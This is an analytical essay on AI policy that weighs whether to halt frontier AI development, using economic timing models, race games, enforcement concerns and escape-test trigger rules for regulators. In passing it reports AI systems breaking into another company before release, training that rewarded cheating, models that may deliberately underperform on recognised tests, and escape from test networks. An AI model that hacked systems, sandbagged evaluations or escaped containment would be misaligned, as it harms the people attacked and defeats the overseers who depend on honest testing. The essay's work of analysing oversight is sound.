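Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The argument from lost benefits combines hopes like his with two premises, that a halt would delay the cures and wealth AI could bring and that the reduction in risk would not make up for the delay.

The economist Charles Jones modelled the trade-off. In the first version of the model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of human extinction. Society should keep using AI as long as:

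value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption ≤ growth from AI ÷ yearly risk of extinction

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10, so society should start using AI and stop when the left side reaches 10. The left side rises as people get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying.

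How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the left side reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk is 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, and society should not use AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

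A second version has a single risk of extinction when people first adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

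In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives justify far more risk, because they add years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so these figures count against a permanent ban much more than against a delay. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. If extinction is worse than that, the cutoffs should be lower.

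#### The risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day while humanity waits. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it would add only 20 years, the cutoff is 33% (1 − 40/60).

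Bostrom then assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

current risk × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁

With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the best delays are:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
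|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, unless the initial risk is extreme. The risk soon becomes acceptable when research is very fast.

This version of the model overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that 1 in 40 people (2.5%) die each year, but the current figure is about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people a year at 170,000 deaths a day. The model spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining lives, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75%, the 8-month delay in the table becomes more than 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it shows how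 much the answer depends on this simplification.

#### One year against one percentage point

A simpler calculation compares the lives lost through a year's delay with the lives saved by lowering the risk of extinction. Lowering that risk by one percentage point saves 83 million lives on average, which is 1% of the world's 8.3 billion people. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would eventually prevent every death, a year's delay would lose 62 million lives, so it would have to lower the risk by 0.75 points to save as many. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.37 points.

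The delay also costs income. Suppose that people have 40 years to live, and that consumption grows by 10% a year with advanced AI and 2% without it, as in Jones's second model. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, losing a year of the faster growth is as bad as 1 percentage point of risk. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, the loss is as bad as 0.3 percentage points.

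If we count both lives and income, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1 to 1.75 percentage points. If research during that year would remove a tenth of the risk, the delay is worthwhile when the risk is 20% (a 2-point reduction) but not when it is 5% (a 0.5-point reduction). Counting future generations would favour delay, since extinction would prevent all of them from living and a year's wait would affect them little.

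Ordinary valuations of life also imply that people should pay a lot for a small reduction in their risk of death. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that in most scenarios this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Delaying AI is only one way to reduce the risk, and more safety research may cost less.

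#### Whose operation it is

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's approach leaves out future generations and assumes that people care mainly about how long and how well they live. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

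The lack of consent is a serious weakness in the surgery analogy, because a patient chooses only for themselves and a developer would be choosing for everyone. People's interests also differ. If superintelligence would add 20 years to every life, then under Bostrom's simple rule someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, and someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. But a halt would also need some kind of consent, since some people would die as a result.

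Bostrom does not treat *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a policy recommendation. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that considering only existing people is not the stance he would endorse overall. In the paper's more detailed models, the best choice is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which includes a pause of months or a few years once a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself.

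### Rivals who would keep going

In November 2026 Amodei gave three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development. He said that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first of these reasons assumes that rivals would continue during a halt, gain the lead, and be more dangerous with it than the developer that halted. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a careful developer leads and 15% if a careless one does. If the careful developer has a 70% chance of leading, the overall risk is 8%. If it halts and that chance drops to 30%, the overall risk rises to 12%.

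There is good evidence for the first assumption. TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier* reports that President Trump in September rejected a slowdown, saying that it would let China catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed the American companies' proposals as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and his plan keeps American controls on chip exports, so officials in Beijing could easily see it as a plan to keep China behind.

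Whether rivals would gain the lead depends on how long the halt lasts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause of a few months would therefore shrink the lead but not eliminate it. Bostrom considers this a relatively attractive kind of pause because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But no American company has a long lead over the others, so a single company could not pause for long before another caught up.

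The assumption that rivals are more dangerous has less support. The break-ins that developers acknowledged in 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies that would supposedly lose their lead in a halt. Their rivals may have had worse incidents and kept quiet, but nobody can assume that the leaders are more careful.

#### Why a race can be bad for everyone in it

Developers may race even if they would all be better off stopping. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they can expect to lose by reaching their goal. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a broadly similar model to explain why the United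 States and China are speeding up their investment despite acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. People who agree often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes this description, and simple payoffs show what the dispute depends on. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country and costs its rival 10, while a catastrophe costs each of them 100. A second racer adds 5 points to the risk. The table shows what one country can expect:

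| Risk if only one country races | Choice | If the rival halts | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Halt | 0 | −15 |
| 5% | Race | +5 | −10 |
| 20% | Halt | 0 | −30 |
| 20% | Race | −10 | −25 |

With a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and a treaty would need penalties to hold. With a 20% risk, racing is better only if the rival races. Two governments that both believed the risk was 20% would each want to keep a joint halt, as long as each could see that the other had stopped. The incentives change at 10%, where the expected loss from a catastrophe equals the prize for winning.

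The rivalry argument is therefore a reason against a halt by one side, but it supports a joint halt if both governments think the risk is high enough. The two governments are far from agreeing to one, but they have started to cooperate on a smaller measure. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### How a halt could make things worse

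Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Some are political; for example, a premature pause could make people unwilling to support a later one. Others involve how a pause ends, how it is enforced and what research is done during it.

#### Chips and ideas pile up

If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a halt, they can advance much faster when it ends. Gan assumes that a leading lab's computing power doubles every six months, and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 18 months for the final stretch to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. After a year's halt, the lab has four times as much computing power. If that doubles the speed of research, the final stretch takes about 11 months instead of 18, and new ideas would shorten it further. Even without new ideas, the halt delays the arrival of such AI by only about five months, and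 people have less time to adjust during the most dangerous period.

The best reply also comes from Gan's model. A lab that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power to repeat the original 18-month path, instead of the half it would once have needed, and can use the computing power it saves for safety. In Gan's scenario, a policy of this kind leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. It loses 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and customers would get nothing for the first two. Another version loses about 4%, but only if safety research is more productive than the first version requires.

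None of these risk figures was measured. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The growth in computing power is real, but nobody has seen how companies would use their chips after a halt. The reply also requires a limit on the pace of development after the halt, since a company free to use all its new chips for research would have a strong incentive to do so.

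#### Enforcement gives someone power

To enforce a halt, inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, and governments might have to restrict research and the publication of models. Bostrom fears that these measures could lead to a more totalitarian future. A halt that exempted national security work could also move AI development from companies to the military, with less public oversight.

Kapoor and Narayanan develop this worry in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, an inspection agency and sometimes military force, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They think AI has no such bottleneck, so governments would need ever stricter controls as models became cheaper to train. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports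 of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

The encryption case shows that governments can overreach when a technology frightens them, but also that a democracy can reverse course, since courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions. The claim about bottlenecks is too strong as long as frontier training depends on thousands of specialised chips. Continued development could also concentrate power if one company or government became the first to control a superintelligence. The evidence on both sides consists mostly of historical analogies.

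#### Researchers lose the newest models

A halt to training could leave safety researchers studying outdated models. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once the final system exists. His prediction is consistent with Amodei's view that newer models are more useful to study, but it is a conjecture.

Researchers could still study existing models during a halt, and if those models are as informative as Amodei says, they would provide years of work. This objection is therefore weak against a short halt and stronger against one lasting decades. Existing models could also still cause harm during a halt, since, as Gan points out, a pause removes only the danger of moving to stronger ones.

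A halt could also outlast its purpose. A commentator at the National University of Singapore complained in 2026 that Anthropic had raised the idea of a pause without saying what safety research must achieve before development resumes. Without such a condition, successive officials could keep finding reasons to extend the halt.

### Acting on weak evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor make their best-known case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They call a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth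 in 2032. Later measurements ruled out an impact.

They argue that while experts disagree this deeply, governments should choose policies that help under many views of the risk, or at least do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This favours resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Most of the measures they propose would be useful in any future. These include early warning systems, research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks. They admit that other measures, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

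They argue mainly against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. In their view, it leaves a few companies in charge, keeps outside safety researchers away from the best models, and fails completely if one model leaks. A halt for everyone would avoid some of these problems, since no company could pull ahead, but it would need many of the same controls.

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson largely accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's economic effects but not their view of its dangers. They read his essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson 2026), as supporting "extraordinary" restrictions on AI companies. They replied that measures are harder to justify if they anticipate harm that nobody has demonstrated, bypass normal lawmaking, or burden people who are not responsible for the harm. The last point works well for misuse, where the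 criminal is responsible and the developer only made the tool, but poorly for loss of control, because the developer trained the system that does the damage.

#### Failures with no recovery

Resilience worked against computer worms because engineers could repair the machines and fix the vulnerabilities afterwards. It does much less against a disaster that leaves nobody able to make repairs. Suppose recoverable failures have an expected harm of 10, of which resilience would remove 8, and an irreversible catastrophe would cause a harm of 1,000, which resilience would not reduce. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, the total expected harm is 11 and resilience removes most of it, but at 10% the total is 110 and resilience still removes only 8. This example slightly understates the value of resilience, since well-defended networks would also make it harder for an escaped AI system to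 seize computers.

The requirement that policies do no harm if their assumptions are wrong also applies to continued development. If AI turns out not to be a normal technology, continuing at full speed could be the most harmful policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue from their principle about restricting freedom, but they could not claim that their approach is the safer choice under uncertainty.

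#### What 2026 adds

Parts of *AI as Normal Technology* now look wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, and wrote that such behaviour would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. But OpenAI continued testing despite weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI agents trained to pursue a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's models, whose training had sometimes rewarded cheating, were effective enough to break into another company. Gradual adoption offered no protection either, because the failure happened before release.

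Other facts about the incident fit the case against halting. The harm was small, and the victim, Hugging Face, stopped the attack. A commentator in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) calls the incident a human failure to control AI agents and reports that the attack was slower than people had assumed, which left time to intervene. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to share open security tools. Advocates of resilience recommend this kind of response, although attackers can use openly available models too.

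AI's recent advances are also mixed evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor always distinguished what AI can do from how quickly organisations adopt it, so a solved Millennium Prize problem does not refute them, and the small effect on employment so far supports them. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. They accept that an attacker does not have to wait for others to adopt AI. An AI company that uses its own models to build better ones does not have to wait either, and Amodei believes this has made progress drastically faster since the summer. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and said he was not losing sleep over AI that improves itself. The position therefore depends on people noticing a discontinuity in time to change course.

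### Which halts the arguments oppose

| Argument | What it counts against | If the estimated risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | Any slowing, in proportion to its length | It fails once a year's delay lowers the risk by more than 1 or 2 points |
| Rivals | A halt by one side that outlasts its lead | It stops counting against a joint halt if both sides accept the estimate |
| Accumulated chips and ideas | A halt with no limits on what follows | It gets stronger, because a sudden jump is more dangerous |
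| Concentrated power | A long halt with strict enforcement | It stands, but the danger may outweigh it |
| Loss of new models to study | A very long halt | It stands |
| Weak evidence | Any costly restriction | It fails if better evidence is the reason for the rise |

Only the arguments from delayed benefits and weak evidence apply to every kind of slowdown, and both weaken as the risk rises or the evidence for it improves. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and thinks a year's research would remove a tenth of it, can reject even a well-designed joint slowdown solely because it delays the benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 20% cannot reject it on that ground alone, but still has good reasons to oppose a halt by one country, a halt with no condition for ending it, or a halt that lets companies use all their accumulated chips the day it ends.

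## Rules that tie a halt to future evidence

People who disagree about halting frontier development now may still agree on what would justify a halt later. They can choose a trigger, an observation named in advance that obliges a company or government to act. Suppose a halt would mean losing benefits worth 10 units, and the trigger is a model that escapes from its developer and keeps running on other people's computers. A sceptic who gives this a 2% chance of happening in the next three years expects to lose 0.2 units by promising to halt. Someone who gives it a 60% chance expects to lose 6 units, but thinks the halt would be worth it by then. If the escape happened, the sceptic might well agree that a halt was worth it, because they had thought the escape so unlikely.

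For a rule that ties a halt to a future observation, both sides have to agree beforehand that the observation would be evidence of danger, and such observations are hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, participants expected one of their best test questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides' risk estimates by only about 1 point.

### What a trigger needs

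People with opposite views of AI should be able to agree on whether a trigger has occurred. "The model escaped from the test network in 6 of 200 attempts" leaves them little to dispute, but "the model has become dangerous" is too vague to use. The trigger has to occur early enough for the response to work. It should also be hard to game, because a company that loses money when a model fails has a reason to test less rigorously, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. The rule must state who does what, by when, and what would end the restriction.

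Suppose regulators decide that a model is too dangerous to run under ordinary security once it can break out of a test network half the time. The odds of success double every two months. Developers need four months to build stronger containment. Testers repeat the test every two months, so they may notice a change two months late. They allow another two months because users often get more out of a model than its testers did. The trigger therefore has to come eight months before the danger level:

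odds at the trigger = odds at the danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Eight months is four doublings, so the odds at the trigger are 1 to 16, a success rate of about 6%.

A model at that level would escape three times in 50 attempts on average. But if the rule requires three escapes in 50, such a model will stay below the limit by luck 42% of the time. If a single escape is enough, it will do so only 5% of the time, but a much weaker model with a success rate of 1% will set off the rule about 40% of the time. With 200 attempts and a limit of six escapes, both errors fall to about 2%. The complete rule might look like this:

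| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Six or more escapes in 200 attempts |
| Tester | An outside evaluator, before the company uses the model internally |
| Report | To the company and the regulator on the same day |
| Response | Within three days, the company moves the model to isolated machines and stops training more capable ones |
| End of the restriction | No escapes from the new containment in 300 attempts |

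By the rule of three, 300 attempts without an escape would be unlikely if the true escape rate were above 1%. These numbers are invented, and a real regulator would have to justify each one. The evaluator would also have to physically disconnect the test network, because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of similar skills.

### Company promises since 2023

AI companies adopted rules of this kind before any government did. In September 2023 the research organisation now called METR proposed "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published one the same month. Anthropic's policy defined levels of dangerous capability and committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. That month,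 at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The AI risk researcher Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments".

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required. The approach worked roughly as its designers intended. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards, so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

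Other changes went further. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to admit the change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone, and that promises by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. An online summary, *What's Happening Now*, describes the new policy as committing Anthropic to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, but leaving it much less constrained.

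Kaplan describes the incentives fairly, but his explanation is also a reason to doubt every voluntary trigger. Suppose five frontier companies would each honour their trigger with probability 80%, and each would drop its promise if any other company broke one. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five promises hold is only 33%.

The law has begun to cover developers' safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish them. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

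The early policies also concentrated on misuse, such as help with weapons. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* argues that some of the most extreme risks may arise only after AI can greatly speed up AI research. A trigger for that ability would have to take effect before the speedup, because there would be less time to respond afterwards.

### What governments ask for

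Government measures differ in what evidence they require and who has to produce it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and run its own tests. If a test raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

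The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

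The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is based on the view that the case for a halt has already been made. According to a November article in Reason, it would pause advanced development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Officials would still need evidence that a particular system has those traits, but not that it is dangerous.

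| Measure | Evidence required | Who produces it | What can follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious concern after a test | Developer and Commission | Orders, withdrawal, fines | Binding law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evidence that a model is dangerous | Independent organisations | Government can block it | Bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Evidence good enough for approval | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Bill, not law |
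| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Government evaluators | Blocked release, limits on growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only that a system is of a banned kind | Not the developer's task to prove danger or safety | Ban, and a pause in advanced development | Bill, not law |
| White House accord | Reports on whether controls work | Company teams and an outside auditor | Company fixes the problem | Voluntary |
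| US–China incident channel | An AI-related incident | Either government | Communication | Agreement between governments, not a treaty |

If the evidence about a new model is inconclusive, MONITOR would keep it off the market, while the EU Act would let it stay. The EU Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which may put events like the July break-in beyond the Commission's powers.

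The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since it first appeared. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, announced the original on July 23, with sponsors from both parties. According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, that version would have let the government suspend a model's development or release, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to it.

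SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. Its sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues point out that it is also the first to address pacing directly. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department could make companies keep capability growth within set limits. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

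The strength of such a rule depends on the body that applies it. In comments on an earlier plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

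#### The accord and the hotline

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports. The accord has no capability threshold and does not require anyone to stop. It creates no new legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". His administration's task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

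A week before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A warning from the other country could be useful if a model spread across borders. But neither government has promised to halt anything after receiving one, and Trump said he did not want to cooperate much because the United States was ahead.

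### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's position is an example of waiting for evidence without naming a trigger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so laws written then might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency first and planned to use what it revealed to design binding rules later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here", mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous frontier models could be to computer security. He proposed mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and government power to block a release.

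That is a reasonable sequence, but nobody had agreed beforehand that this discovery would end the transparency stage. Amodei also expects that stricter rules may become necessary when AI systems are less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, but no tester could check a model against that comparison.

His second essay on pacing, published on November 30, proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five principles:

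1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block both release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
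5. If a model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security, the company may not train or release it.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has begun with 14. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Researchers who use the old model during the wait lose a third of the progress they could have made, which is about 5 days' worth in a 14-day wait and 30 in a 90-day wait. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, they lose about 13 and 81 days' worth. The same rule therefore slows companies more as AI becomes more important to their research.

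Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. The company gives something up by taking these steps, but they are weak as rules. Amodei calls them experiments. He said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but he has not named a test for deciding whether progress is satisfactory.

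#### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this claim the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that careless developers can make things much worse, but he does not accept that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

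Mowshowitz also attacks the "Race to the Top", Amodei's idea that a leading company can spread good safety practices because rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its own standards are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

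The dispute matters most for the fifth principle. If Amodei is right, safety work will usually catch up after a model reaches a threshold, and development will resume after a delay. But the rule would become an indefinite halt if safety work took decades to catch up, as Mowshowitz thinks it may. People with very different expectations could therefore support the rule, provided that the company cannot decide for itself when safety has caught up.

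Despite the criticisms, the two agree that states should remain free to go beyond a federal law on frontier AI and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz adds that liability alone is not enough, because the incentives are misaligned.

### How triggers fail

A trigger can fail because it comes too late, because someone moves the threshold, or because the evidence never leaves the company. In the earlier example, with a 5% risk, waiting for a warning was better than acting at once only if the warning was more than 81% reliable. To be that reliable, a trigger would have to avoid each of these three failures about 93% of the time, assuming they are independent.

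#### The danger arrives first

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before they were released, so a trigger that applied only at release would have come too late. SAFE would have evaluators test models before internal use, and Amodei's principles would apply from the start of training. Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task models can complete was doubling every four months. If that rate continues, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months.

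Faster progress also reduces the safety margin of a trigger that was early enough when regulators chose it. In the escape example, regulators set the threshold four doublings before the danger. If the odds begin to double every month, they get four months' notice instead of eight. That is just enough time to build the containment, but only if testers have not underestimated the model and notice at once that it has crossed the threshold. Regulators could guard against this by tying the threshold to the measured speed of progress.

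#### The threshold moves

Governments also move thresholds. A draft of Trump's June executive order on AI gave the government 90 days to examine models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, industry objected and the final order cut this to 30. The order left the details to a group led by the National Security Agency. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls this framework secretive, and if the threshold is secret, the public cannot tell whether anyone has moved it.

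A company can have good reason to change a threshold. Companies set their first thresholds when they knew little about how to measure dangerous abilities, and some may have been too low. But a company that raises its threshold when a model turns out to be harmless should also be ready to lower it after an incident. A simple safeguard is to apply changes only to models whose training has not begun, and to require an outsider's approval. The company could then correct a bad rule without using the change to avoid a halt on a model it had already started training.

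#### The evidence stays inside

Under the White House accord, the auditors report to the company's own board. If they find that a model can escape its test environment, the accord does not require the company to tell the government or the public. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and said that if transparency is voluntary, companies will decide how much to disclose.

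Evaluators inside the company can help only if they are allowed to report what they find. The reporting thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too high to cover most early warnings. A rule requiring both the evaluator and the company to report a trigger would be harder to evade, because each would know that the other might tell the regulator.

### What happened after the summer's warnings

The incidents of 2026 offer a partial test of whether warnings lead to action. Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face break-in emerged. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The accord, which addresses models that hack other systems, came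 ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

Some of the activity had other causes. Trump signed the executive order in June, before the break-in became public. FRONTIER appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its sponsors had developed it from an earlier draft. Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's six-week delay. Politicians also faced an election in November, and many voters were unhappy about AI.

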